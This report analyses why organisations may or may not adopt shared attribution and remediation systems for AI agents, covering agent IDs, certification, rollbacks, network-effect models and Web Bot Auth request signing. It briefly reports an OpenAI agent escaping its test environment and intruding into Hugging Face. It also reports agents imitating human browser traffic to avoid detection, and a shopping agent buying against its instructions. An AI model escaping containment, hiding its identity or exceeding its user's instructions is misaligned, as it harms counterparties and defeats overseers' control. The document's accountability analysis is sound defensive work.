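# Adoption of shared attribution and remediation systems for AI agents: incentives, coordination problems and the case for mandates

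## What attribution and remediation systems are, and who has to adopt them

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as browsing, buying or sending messages, with limited human direction. Agents use the same websites, phone lines and payment systems as people, so the other party often cannot tell that it is dealing with an agent, or whose agent it is. Attribution means linking an action to a particular agent and to a person or organisation that can answer for it. Remediation means detecting, reporting, stopping, reversing or compensating for harm an agent does. Researchers have proposed shared systems for both.

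Most of these systems need several organisations to take part, and an early adopter may pay for a system that becomes useful only once others join. Organisations may therefore not adopt a design even if it works well technically.

### A purchasing agent and three shops

Suppose an office manager asks an AI purchasing agent to buy 40 pens, 40 mugs and 40 phone chargers for new staff. The agent takes 40 to mean 40 boxes. It orders the pens from a stationer, the mugs from a kitchenware shop and the chargers from an electronics shop. At each shop it checks out as a guest, pays with a temporary card number and gives a parcel depot as the delivery address.

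The office manager is the user. The developer is the organisation that builds the model or the agent product, here an AI company. The deployer is the organisation that runs the agent for users or for its own business, here a procurement service that builds on the AI company's model and sells the agent to small offices. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT Agent. The shops are counterparties, a term for anyone an agent deals with, including individual people and other agents.

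When an agent's developer and deployer are separate, neither may have complete information about it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documented 30 prominent agents, found this on platforms where businesses configure their own agents. The platform cannot anticipate every use, and the business cannot inspect the underlying model.

The shops have even less information. Each has an order, a card number, an address and some web traffic that looks like a person using Chrome. None of this identifies the procurement service, which is best placed to find the fault and stop the agent before it places another mistaken order. The stationer also can't find out that two other shops have the same problem.

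Real products behaved much like this at the end of 2025. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Six explicitly imitated ordinary Chrome traffic, and only seven published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could check. Only ChatGPT Agent used request signing, which adds a cryptographic signature to a web request so that the receiving site can check who sent it. These figures come from public documents, so a missing entry may only mean that a company didn't document what its agent does. But Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) ran a direct test in *FP-Agent*, sending seven browsing agents through shopping, flight-booking and forum tasks on a website they controlled. The bot detection sold by Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, caught one of the seven.

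Better detection would only partly solve the shops' problem. Wang and colleagues trained their own classifier on typing, scrolling and mouse movements, and it caught all seven. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) distinguished six agent products from one another, from humans and from older crawlers with 100% accuracy, again on their own test site. But such a classifier gives a shop only the name of a product, and many offices may be running that product at once.

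The missing information exists, but different parties hold different pieces of it. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain that the victim sees the harmful actions, while the company hosting the model has logs tied to a customer account but no efficient way to find the relevant session. Their main example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by an OpenAI agent that had escaped its test environment. Hugging Face contained the attack and began reconstructing it, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its evaluations. Nobody knew whose agent it was until the two investigations came together. Chocron and colleagues point out that investigators can usually trace a single case to the responsible party, given time and legal powers. They cannot do this for every incident at the speed agents produce them, and nobody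 will open a cross-company investigation over a minor one.

### The components

Most of what follows uses the framework in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape how it interacts with others. It draws an analogy to road safety, where traffic lights and speed cameras are infrastructure but driver training, which changes the driver, is not. It distinguishes three functions: attribution, interaction and response, the last of which roughly matches remediation. Interaction includes separate channels for agent traffic, human oversight of an agent's actions, and ways for agents to communicate and make binding commitments.

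**Identity binding** means checking a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. In the example, the procurement service checks the office's company registration at sign-up and records that these three orders came from that customer's agent. The name need not be public. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold it and release it only when needed, much as internet providers can share subscriber details in a criminal investigation. The stationer might see only that the order came from a verified business, and learn which one if there is a dispute.

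**Certification** produces credentials, which are signed statements about an agent that a counterparty can check. Suppose the procurement service claims that its agent asks a human to confirm any order above 500 euros. A body called the issuer checks the claim and signs it, and the electronics shop's checkout looks for that credential before accepting a large order. If the claim turns out to be false, the issuer revokes the credential. Credentials are only as reliable as the checking behind them. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

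An **agent ID** is a verifiable identifier for one running agent, with information attached such as its deployer or its certificates. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) developed this idea earlier. In its simplest version, the identifier has two parts, one shared by every copy of the system and one unique to each copy, or instance. The second part lets a shop block one faulty instance of a purchasing agent without blocking others that may be placing valid orders for other offices. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends that IDs distinguish between otherwise identical agents.

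A "verifiable" ID has to withstand an attacker who alters it in transit, forges one from the procurement service, or copies a genuine one onto another agent. Ordinary web encryption protects against alteration, and a digital signature protects against forgery. Copying is harder to prevent because the ID must be cryptographically tied to what the agent actually sends. Even with these protections, the shop still has to trust whoever wrote the ID.

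With IDs, the three shops would each log the same identifier next to the order, without needing to know about one another. The procurement service would receive three complaints under one ID and could see that they all came from one broken agent. Existing identifiers do not allow this. An API token, the key a service issues to a piece of software, is valid only for that service. A user account identifies the customer but not which of the customer's agents acted, and an internet address can change or be shared by many people.

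**Incident reporting** collects complaints, filters out the spurious ones and passes the rest to someone who can act on them. Chan and colleagues want agents as well as people to be able to file reports, since only an agent may have observed what another agent did. Without an ID for the agent it dealt with, the kitchenware shop can describe the order but has nowhere to send the report. Chan and colleagues concede that the counterparty of an anonymous agent may have little information to give an investigator.

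A **rollback** voids or undoes an action an agent has already taken. It needs a mechanism for reversing the action and an interface through which someone can request the reversal, along with a record of the action. Rolling back an order for mugs, for example, would mean cancelling the order, refunding the buyer and returning the mugs to stock. Banks already do something similar when they void fraudulent payments. Some actions cannot be undone, especially those that cause physical injury, and the remaining remedy is compensation. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), practices for managing the risks of agents vary considerably in maturity, and those for systems of several interacting agents are still being researched.

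### What works for a single adopter

Whether a component is useful before many organisations have it matters more for adoption than any technical detail. Chan and colleagues observe that agent IDs are useful only if other parties can recognise them, while rollbacks help with malfunctions straight away, even if few organisations have them.

The procurement service could hold every order in its own queue for an hour and let the office manager cancel it. This would have caught the order for 40 boxes, and it would work from the first day without any shop knowing about it. If the service instead attaches an ID to every order, the money it spends is wasted unless some checkouts read the IDs.

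Agent IDs therefore have a network effect, meaning that each user gains more as more others use the system. Joining becomes worthwhile without further help only once the share of adopters passes a threshold called the critical mass. What an early adopter spends before that point is its first-mover cost. Network effects can later cause lock-in, where a widely used system stays in place although a better one exists, because nobody gains by switching alone.

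Rollbacks, however, work without others' cooperation only within the adopter's own systems. Once the order for mugs has left the queue, the procurement service cannot cancel it without the kitchenware shop, and only the shop or the payment company can refund the money. So the same component can be a private tool before checkout and a shared system afterwards. Identity binding and incident reporting are also partly private and partly shared.

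| Component | Who must build it | Who must accept it | Does it work alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | A deployer or platform that checks identities, or a third party that holds them | Users, who hand over proof; counterparties, who rely on the link | Partly. A platform can bind its own users, but an outside shop gains only if it can use the link |
| Certification | An issuer, with a deployer willing to undergo checks | Counterparties, who must read the credential and trust the issuer | No |
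| Agent IDs | Deployers, or users who run their own agents | Counterparties, who must read, log and act on the ID | No |
| Incident reporting | A deployer, an industry body or a regulator | Counterparties, who file reports; deployers, who respond | Partly. A deployer can take complaints about its own agents, if the victim knows which deployer to contact |
| Rollbacks | Whoever controls the system where the action took effect | Inside one firm, nobody else; outside it, the shop or payment company | Yes for actions still inside the firm, no for orders already placed elsewhere |

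### Adoption between strangers

A company that uses agents for its own bookkeeping can give each one an ID and require every internal system to read it, because one management decides for all of them. Chan and colleagues expect adoption to be harder between organisations, which may choose incompatible systems. Existing identity technology also has difficulty between organisations. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, South and colleagues (2025) describe a financial adviser agent that collects a user's data from a bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. No single identity provider can vouch for the agent at all three. In longer chains, where agents create further agents, an action may cross four or five organisational boundaries. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) states that no organisation can put together or verify the resulting chain alone.

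Small versions of this problem already arise in shopping. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under 30 dollars but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction and the payment service has the charge. All three may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task. The retailer saw a valid access token, which the user may have approved weeks earlier, and the instruction not to buy never left the provider's systems. PYMNTS reported in *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) that a bank, too, may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

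Similarly, even a perfect agent ID would show only that the order for 40 boxes came from the office manager's agent. The procurement service holds the instruction to buy 40 pens, and the stationer has no right to see it.

Before the agent arrived, the procurement service had no contract with any of the shops. The shops had no arrangement with one another, and the AI company may never hear of the shops. The question is whether organisations with no prior obligations to each other will build, present and accept attribution and remediation systems, and whether enough of them will do so before agents cause serious harm. Those who pay for these systems are often not those who benefit. The alternative to waiting is a mandate, meaning a legal duty to use, require or support such systems.

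## Who pays, who benefits and why few want to go first

Suppose the procurement service attaches an ID to every order its agent places. The work involves the AI company that built the model, the service, the office manager and the shops, and some of them would pay for benefits that go to others.

### Costs and benefits for each party

The AI company's main cost as developer is engineering. Its software has to generate an identifier for each running copy of the agent, attach it to outgoing requests and record which copies started which others. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues also want the ID to link to a system card, the document that describes a system and its risks, and to a database of past incidents. Somebody has to keep both current. The paper notes that as of April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 but had not updated the system card since the first release.

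A public record of incidents can also damage a developer's reputation. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that this could make companies reluctant to take part in incident reporting, and proposes confidential reports like those used in aviation. Taking part does give a developer with a careful product a way to prove it. Hospitals and government offices already require many software products to meet quality standards, and a developer whose agents carry the right credentials could sell to them more easily. Faster investigation mostly helps other people. When the order for 40 boxes goes wrong, the stationer learns whom to call, and the AI company may have to respond. A developer that skips all this work saves money and leaves the shops to deal with the returns.

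The procurement service, as deployer, pays to run the system, which includes checking customers' identities, storing the link between each ID and a customer account, and answering complaints. An attacker could steal the stored links, and a government could demand them. Checking the agent's actions also slows it down. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, an ordinary database permission check takes microseconds, but checking whether an action fits the user's task may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. If each tool call needed a 100-millisecond check, a job with 100 calls would take ten seconds longer.

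The rules also burden the deployer's own engineers. If registering an agent is slow, some of them will run it on a shared key instead. The same review defines a shadow agent as one that can use a company's tools even though the company has never registered it and nobody there is responsible for it. Strict rules can therefore make a company's agents harder to trace than they were before.

The procurement service's benefit from signing depends largely on the shops. A site might raise its rate limits for agents that carry an ID, or let them skip a CAPTCHA, the test meant to keep software out. Three complaints under one ID would also help the service find its fault. But signing can hurt the service even when it works as intended, because a site that recognises the agent can block it and an injured party that can trace it can sue.

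The office manager, as the user, mainly gives up privacy, and the procurement service decides how much. Chan and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper that even when an ID contains no name, timestamps and details of the agent's activity may be enough to identify its user. They add that sites could record the same ID in many places, as they do with cookies. An agent that runs for months would reveal a lot about its user's preferences, and advertisers could then try to influence what the agent buys. Sites might also rank users by traits that correlate with fraud and turn away people who have done nothing wrong.

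People who run agents on their own computers have no deployer to issue them an ID. If sites began to require IDs, these users would have to stop using their agents there or switch to a company's agent. Chan and colleagues suggest issuing IDs through an automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites the certificates they need for encrypted connections. IDs may also get users' agents admitted to more sites, and they give users a record to cite when they dispute an order.

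The stationer, as counterparty, has to change its checkout. The new code must read the ID, verify the signature, decide whether to trust the issuer and store the identifier with the order. The shop also needs a policy for orders that arrive without an ID. Refusing them loses sales and could shut out conventional software, which has no agent IDs. In exchange, the shop can block one misbehaving agent and knows where to send a complaint. Some of the benefit goes to other shops. If the stationer complains early enough for the procurement service to stop the agent, the electronics shop avoids its mistaken order even if it spent nothing on verification.

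### Who wants agents to carry IDs

*IDs for AI Systems*, by Chan and colleagues, argues that governments, service providers and large companies all have reasons to want IDs, and that each has some way of getting deployers to use them.

Governments want to investigate fraud and already require identity checks for certain financial transactions, so they could require banks to ask for an ID whenever an agent moves a large sum. Service providers want to keep out abusive agents, so they could offer plugins that work only for agents with IDs. Plugins are software connectors that let an agent use a service without clicking through its web pages. Since anyone can write a plugin that ignores this rule, providers could also restrict the service itself, for instance by slowing down any visitor that fails a CAPTCHA and shows no ID. Large companies could cut back their dealings with unidentified agents,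 and software could do the same for individuals, much as browsers warn people about websites without a valid certificate.

Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and they want services to stay open to agents without IDs.

Part of the argument is weaker now. In 2024, a reliable plugin was an attractive reward for carrying an ID because agents struggled with web pages designed for people. Agents can now shop and book flights through ordinary pages, so a deployer loses less by ignoring the plugin. Chan and colleagues warned in their 2025 paper that the chance to steer agents into separate channels might not last.

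The stationer would also be glad if every purchasing agent identified itself, but it may not be willing to pay to rebuild its checkout to read their IDs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, published in September 2026, lists the uneven split of costs and benefits as one of three structural barriers to adoption. The operators of the tools that agents call, such as databases and payment services, would have to verify who delegated what to whom and enforce detailed permissions, while the accountability benefit would go to the people and companies the agents act for.

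The review compares this with TLS certificates, which let a browser check that it has reached the right website, and with DKIM and DMARC, which let a mail server check that a message comes from the domain it names. According to the review, the same split between those who paid and those who benefited slowed the adoption of these earlier technologies.

Chan and colleagues cite web encryption as an encouraging example because it became normal without a central authority enforcing it. Adoption was slow while each website decided for itself, though, and it spread with help from browsers and search engines, which could put pressure on many sites at once. For agents, a large intermediary that verifies signatures for many sites might play a similar role. The demand argument is therefore strongest where a few organisations can impose a condition on everyone else, and weaker for a small shop, which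 has the same interest in IDs but far less leverage.

Two further barriers in the review make this harder. First, enforcement across organisations requires cooperation between companies that may be competitors, and standards bodies can describe what those companies should do but can't compel them. Second, the inconvenience for engineers produces shadow agents. The review states that it does not analyse incentives in depth, so its account of who pays rests on informed analogy, not measurement.

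### Adoption inside one organisation

When one company owns both the agents and the systems they use, the same company pays and benefits. The technology also works better in that setting. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists seven requirements for controlling agents and finds that existing tools handle three of them well inside a single organisation: tracing actions to whoever authorised them, withdrawing permission in time, and keeping logs that nobody can alter undetected. All three fail at the organisation's boundary because no single company holds the complete chain of records.

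The review illustrates this by rating example set-ups. It rates Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a cloud platform for running agents, "substantial" for tracing and for logging, although the platform traces an action to a software role and not to the person who asked for it. A workflow in which one company's agent hands a task to another company's agent scores "none" on all seven requirements. The review constructed this workflow from protocol documents because it found no documented real example, so the score shows what current protocols lack but not how often companies run into trouble.

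Many companies have not installed the tools even within their own systems. The review cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit organisation for computer security, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. Strata Identity, which sells software for managing the identities of people and agents, commissioned and financed the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The 285 responses came from IT and security professionals in September and October 2025.

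The review goes too far in concluding that, if the sample is representative, accountability is absent in about three-quarters of deployments. In Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), 46% of respondents could trace actions to "a human or system" in some environments, 16% were unsure and only 9% could not do it at all. Tracing to either is easier than tracing to a human, so the share that can always find a responsible person may be lower than 28%.

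These firms could track their own agents without anyone else's cooperation. Still, only 21% had a real-time register of them, and 44% used or planned to use static API keys, which work for whoever holds them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a later survey in which 68% could not clearly tell agents' activity from people's. Some of this is probably delay rather than refusal, since 40% of respondents to the first survey said their organisations were raising identity and security budgets because of agents. Even so, firms can be slow to adopt a system that would help them from the first day. A system that also depends on other organisations has a further problem, which can be illustrated with a small model.

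### A model of signing and verifying

The model has two groups. Deployers decide whether to sign their agents' requests, and sites decide whether to verify signatures. Let *a* be the share of agents that sign and *s* the share of sites that verify. For simplicity, the model assumes that every deployer runs the same number of agents and every site receives the same amount of agent traffic.

Signing costs a deployer *c* per year and is worth *b* × *s* per year, where *s* is the share of sites that verify and *b* is what signing would be worth if they all did. A deployer therefore signs if the benefit exceeds the cost, which happens when *s* > *c*/*b*. Verifying costs a site *k* per year and is worth *v* × *a* per year, where *a* is the share of agents that sign and *v* is what verifying would be worth if they all did. A site therefore verifies if *a* > *k*/*v*.

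In an invented example, *c* = 2, *b* = 10, *k* = 3 and *v* = 10, in thousands of euros per year. A deployer gains by signing once more than 2/10, or 20%, of sites verify. A site gains by verifying once more than 3/10, or 30%, of agents sign.

| Sites that verify | Agents that sign | Deployer's net gain from signing | Site's net gain from verifying | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | −2 | −3 | Nobody joins |
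| 10% | 10% | −1 | −2 | Early adopters give up |
| 25% | 10% | +0.5 | −2 | Deployers join, sites give up |
| 10% | 40% | −1 | +1 | Sites join, deployers give up |
| 25% | 40% | +0.5 | +1 | Both groups join |
| 100% | 100% | +8 | +7 | Nobody leaves |

If nobody has adopted the system, that situation is stable. A deployer that signs alone pays 2 and gets nothing, because no site reads the signature, and a site that verifies alone pays 3 but has no signatures to verify. A small trial doesn't help, because with 10% of deployers and 10% of sites taking part, every participant loses money and has a reason to stop.

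"Everybody adopts" is stable too. A deployer that stopped signing would save 2 and lose 10, and a site that stopped verifying would save 3 and lose 10. If a tenth of each group dropped out by accident, the benefits to the remaining adopters would still far exceed their costs, and the dropouts would gain by coming back. The same organisations, with the same costs and technology, can therefore end up with either full adoption or no adoption. They all prefer full adoption, but no organisation can bring it about alone.

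In this example, the critical mass is 20% of sites for the deployers and 30% of agents for the sites. A first mover's loss depends on how long the other side takes to reach it. A site that verifies for two years while no agents sign loses 6. If everyone then adopted at once, the site would gain 7 a year and need most of the third year to recover its loss. A rival that waited would gain the same 7 a year without the earlier loss. So even a site that expects the system to succeed eventually has a reason to let others begin.

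Where only one side has passed its threshold, the outcome depends on how quickly each side reacts. With 25% of sites verifying and 10% of agents signing, deployers want to join and sites want to quit. Adoption spreads if enough deployers join before too many sites quit. A sponsor could also keep sites from quitting by covering their costs. With 1,000 deployers and 1,000 sites, paying 250 sites their full cost of 3,000 euros each would take 750,000 euros a year. Every deployer would then gain by signing, and once more than 300 had signed, every site would gain by verifying and the sponsor could stop paying.

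Full adoption would then be worth 15 million euros a year to the two groups together. But no deployer would spend 750,000 euros to gain 8,000. A sponsor needs either public money or a stake in many sites or agents.

All of this assumes that sites gain from verifying once most agents sign. The complaint in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests that some may not. Suppose verification is still worth 10 when every agent signs, but 8 of that goes to users and deployers, who can now trace mistakes, and the site keeps 2. The site's threshold becomes 3/2, or 150%, so no share of signing agents is high enough. A temporary sponsor would have no lasting effect, because the sites would switch verification off when the payments ended and the deployers would soon have no reason to sign.

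These are different problems, although they look the same from outside because nobody adopts in either case. If sites would gain from full adoption, they need a push to get started. If they wouldn't, somebody has to keep paying them to verify, or the law has to require it. Which problem a site has depends on its *k* and *v*, and neither Chan and colleagues nor the review estimates these values.

### The economics of network effects

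The idea behind the model goes back to Katz and Shapiro (1985), whose *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* studied network effects in products such as telephones, computers and video recorders. Some of these effects are direct, as when each new telephone subscriber gives the others one more person to call. Others are indirect, as when someone who owns a computer benefits from other people buying the same kind because more software will then be written for it. Agent IDs are more like computers in this respect. The procurement service gains nothing directly when a rival's agent starts signing, but more signed agents may persuade more shops to verify.

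In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer is willing to pay *r* + *v*(*y*), where *r* is what the product is worth to that buyer with no other users, *y* is the number of users the buyer expects, and *v*(*y*) is the extra value those users bring. (This *v* is unrelated to the site's gain above.) Buyers must choose before they know how many others will buy, and an outcome is an equilibrium only if their expectations turn out to be correct. There can be several equilibria. For example, if buyers expect one company to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it will dominate.

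Expectations matter in the same way for IDs. A deployer that is sure half of all sites will verify IDs next year may start work today, even if no sites verify them yet. Announcements by large companies can therefore affect adoption before anyone has built anything, if people believe them.

One difference makes the agent case harder. When all products in Katz and Shapiro's model work together, there is exactly one equilibrium, and in it people do buy. Total sales *z* satisfy

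*z* = *n*/(*n* + 1) × (*A* + *v*(*z*)),

where *n* is the number of firms and *A* is the highest stand-alone value that any buyer places on the product, after production costs. Katz and Shapiro assume that *A* is positive, so *z* can't be zero. Somebody always wants the product for its own sake, and those first buyers attract others. If *A* were zero, *z* = 0 would also solve the equation, because *v*(0) is zero. A signature that no site reads is in that position, or worse, since its stand-alone value is zero before costs.

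Katz and Shapiro also concluded that companies with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose making their products compatible with those of other companies, even when compatibility would make society better off, while companies with small networks tend to favour it. Incompatible ID schemes can keep adoption below critical mass even when enough sites verify IDs. If 30% of sites verify IDs, but half of them accept only one scheme and half only another, a deployer that can afford a single scheme reaches 15% of sites, which is below its 20% threshold.

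Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, examined whether the benefits of a common standard can trap an industry in an inferior one. They found that this can't happen if all firms have the same preferences and complete information, but it can when information is incomplete. They called the result excess inertia.

The first of these findings differs from the table, where nobody adopts although everybody would gain, because each organisation in the table takes today's shares as fixed. Suppose instead that organisations decide one after another, and all know that full adoption is worth 7 or 8 to each. The first can then sign, confident that the others will follow, since each will reason the same way. Real deployers have no such confidence. The procurement service doesn't know what a signature is worth to the kitchenware shop, or how many other deployers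 would rather keep their agents unidentified. On Farrell and Saloner's account, this kind of uncertainty is what makes a trap possible, so finding out and publishing what verification is worth to sites could help in itself.

*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) later added the effect of existing users. If many people already use an old standard and switching has to be gradual, early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the cost of being incompatible with everyone else. Existing systems increase this first-mover cost. Shops already have bot detection and fraud checks, and would have to keep running them beside any new system for as long as unsigned agents remain common.

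The 1986 paper also describes the opposite danger, excess momentum, in which a new standard spreads and strands the people who still use the old one. With agents, those stranded could include people who run their own software without an ID. Keeping services open to agents without IDs, as Chan and colleagues recommend, would protect these people but also weaken the pressure on everyone else to sign.

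### Earlier attempts to secure the internet

Internet engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell one another which destinations they can reach, but the basic protocol has no way to verify these claims. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within Pakistan accidentally sent out false routes and took the site down worldwide. Adoption of a verifiable version of BGP has nevertheless been slow, according to Chan and colleagues' 2025 paper. A visible accident may not be enough to get a shared security system adopted when each operator still has to consider what it would gain by moving before the others.

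Two years before the YouTube failure, Chan, Dash and colleagues (2006) noted in *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols* that several secure versions of BGP existed but had seen little adoption. They simulated internet providers that adopt a protocol only when it is in their own interest, and compared which design properties make adoption more likely. The same approach is useful for assessing proposals for agent IDs. A less secure design that becomes worthwhile at 5% adoption may protect more people than a more secure one that becomes worthwhile only at 50%.

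Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, applied models of network value to the problem of getting adoption started. They described policy interventions and deployment strategies, and used them to examine earlier attempts to introduce security technologies. In the model above, such a strategy can lower *c* or *k*, for example with free software that signs or verifies automatically. It can also bring in a group of organisations together so that none has to go first, or give adopters a benefit that doesn't depend on others adopting.

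Bundling is one way to provide such a benefit. If a software kit signs an agent's requests and also includes a logging tool worth 2,500 euros a year to the deployer, the tool alone covers the 2,000 euros that signing costs. *When can bundling help adoption of network technologies or services* considers this approach for internet technologies that have been slow to spread, including IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, and DNSSEC, which secures the lookup of website names. According to the paper, it is hard to predict when bundling will help both technologies. The outcome depends partly on whether users who value one also tend to value the other.

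### What the model leaves out

The organisations in the model are all the same size. Real organisations vary in size, which probably makes adoption easier to start. If one marketplace handles a quarter of all purchases by agents, its decision to adopt takes deployers past the 20% threshold, while the decisions of a thousand small shops might not. Adoption should therefore be measured by share of traffic, and a few companies may control enough of it to determine whether the threshold is reached.

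A site's gain probably isn't proportional to the share of agents that sign, either. When 30% of agents sign, a shop still needs its existing bot detection for the other 70%, so it pays for verification on top of that. It saves much money only once signed traffic is common enough for it to treat unsigned agents as suspicious. The threshold for sites may therefore be well above what the simple formula gives.

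Some deployers also benefit internally from signing, because a company whose agents sign every request can use the signatures to trace its own mistakes, even if no shop verifies them. If this private gain is *h*, the deployer signs when *h* + *bs* > *c*, so its threshold falls to (*c* − *h*)/*b*. With *h* = 1, it needs 10% of sites to verify instead of 20%. With *h* above 2, it signs even if no site verifies. Here *h* includes only gains from the parts of the internal system that also work outside the company. A private log may be enough for a company's own investigations, but it doesn't help the stationer.

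How far these private gains spread adoption depends on how many deployers have them. If 35% of deployers have an *h* above 2, they sign for their own benefit, which passes the 30% threshold at which sites start verifying, and everyone else follows. If only 20% do, those deployers sign, but no site verifies and no other deployer has a reason to join. While signatures rose from 0% to 20%, anyone counting them would see steady progress and no sign that adoption was about to stall.

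## How large intermediaries can start adoption: the case of request signing

The stationer probably has no staff to write software that checks signatures. But many small shops reach the internet through an intermediary, such as a content delivery network or a cloud platform, that handles traffic for many customers. Requests pass through the intermediary's servers before they reach the shop, so the intermediary can check signatures on the shop's behalf. If it does this for all its customers, thousands of shops can start checking signatures on the same day without any of them having to go first.

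Request signing has spread in this way since 2025, through a protocol called Web Bot Auth.

### What one network changes in the model

Suppose nobody in the earlier model has adopted anything yet, and one network switches on verification for the 25% of sites it serves. That is above the 20% threshold at which deployers gain by signing. Signing costs each deployer 2,000 euros a year and is now worth 2,500, so each gains 500. Once more than 30% of agents sign, the sites outside the network gain by verifying too.

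The network also keeps its sites from giving up while they wait for agents to sign their requests. The sites pay almost nothing, because the network writes the software once and runs it for all of them. The network can therefore do the job of the sponsor in the earlier example while paying only for its own engineering, not for each site's expenses.

A platform that runs agents for many deployers can also start adoption from the agent side. If it hosts 35% of all agents and signs all their requests, it immediately takes sites past their 30% threshold.

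Intermediaries have commercial reasons to pay for request signing. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) describes tools the company offers site owners to see who is visiting, decide who gets in and charge for access. A site can't easily charge an agent it can't identify. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells both website protection and a browser for agents, so it gains from adoption by websites and by agents.

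A share of 25% is plausible. *Cloudflare just changed the AI crawler defaults* reports that Cloudflare sits in front of more than 20% of the web. This doesn't show that Cloudflare alone could start adoption, because the 20% threshold comes from invented costs, and Cloudflare's share of all websites may differ from its share of the sites that agents use.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth builds on HTTP Message Signatures, an existing standard for signing web requests. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the version current in September 2026. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. For the procurement service, it would work like this:

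1. The service creates a key pair. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures. Anyone with the public key can check them.
2. It publishes the public key in a file on its own domain, at a fixed path that is the same on every domain.
3. When the agent sends a request to the stationer's site, it adds three headers, which are lines of information that accompany a web request. One names the domain that holds the key file. Another lists the parts of the request that the agent has signed, the key it used and the time when the signature expires. The last contains the signature itself.
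4. The stationer's server, or the network in front of it, fetches the key file and checks the signature. It keeps a copy of the key so that it doesn't have to fetch the file for every request.

The check can succeed or fail, or it can remain undecided, for instance when the key file is temporarily unreachable. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat an undecided result as one clue among several rather than as a pass or a failure.

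The shop and the service don't need any prior contact, which suits an agent that may visit a thousand shops once each. When Cloudflare first proposed the scheme, it pointed out that anyone can copy the name a browser sends to identify itself, and that agreeing on a separate secret with every website is impractical at scale.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the sender held a key listed at a particular web address. If the address is on a domain well known to belong to OpenAI, the signature in practice shows which operator sent the request. If the stationer has never heard of the procurement service's domain, it learns only that today's visitor is the same as last week's. Meunier and Major state that the signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

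The signature also doesn't show which user the agent is working for. All the offices that use the procurement service share one address, so a shop that blocks the address blocks them all. An agent ID would avoid this. Cloudflare acknowledged the problem in November 2026, and its *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents acting for millions of people while websites see only the company in between. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports one remedy, a "Hashed User ID" that lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent. A coalition that has not named its members is taking the question of agent identity to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

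The mistaken order for 40 boxes would carry a valid signature, but the signature might not cover the number of boxes. Web Bot Auth requires an agent to sign only the site's domain or the full web address, along with the location of its keys. The quantity in an order form is usually in the body of the request, and the signature covers the body only if the agent adds a digest, a short code calculated from the contents. Without a digest, the same signature would be valid for 40 pens or 40 boxes, so the stationer could not use it to prove what the agent ordered.

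A further risk of signing only the domain is that anyone who intercepts the request can reuse the signature for other pages on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent went beyond the minimum in a request that Simon Willison, a software developer, recorded in August 2025. It signed the domain, the type of request and the path to the page, but not a digest of the body, and the signature expired after one hour.

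A site cannot tell whether an unsigned request comes from a person, an ordinary program or an agent that is hiding, and Meunier and Major write that their protocol gives sites no grounds for treating such requests differently. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon its address and set up a new one. The protocol is meant for honest operators that want sites to recognise them.

It gives the stationer no way to warn the electronics shop about an agent. An intermediary that serves both shops could fill this gap, since it sees the agent's traffic at both. No single shop can see this, so the shops have another reason to rely on the intermediary's judgement.

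### Deployment since 2025

The first large signer and the first large verifier adopted request signing at about the same time. When Cloudflare published its proposal in May 2025, it quoted an OpenAI engineer saying that OpenAI signed all requests from Operator, its browsing agent at the time. Cloudflare's *Changelog* dates the company's support for verification to 26 June. On 1 July, Cloudflare's *Message Signatures are now part of our Verified Bots Program* (2025) announced that the company's network would check signatures automatically, with no action needed from site owners, starting with sites on its Free and Pro plans. Cloudflare also gave agent operators free signing software, which lowers their costs.

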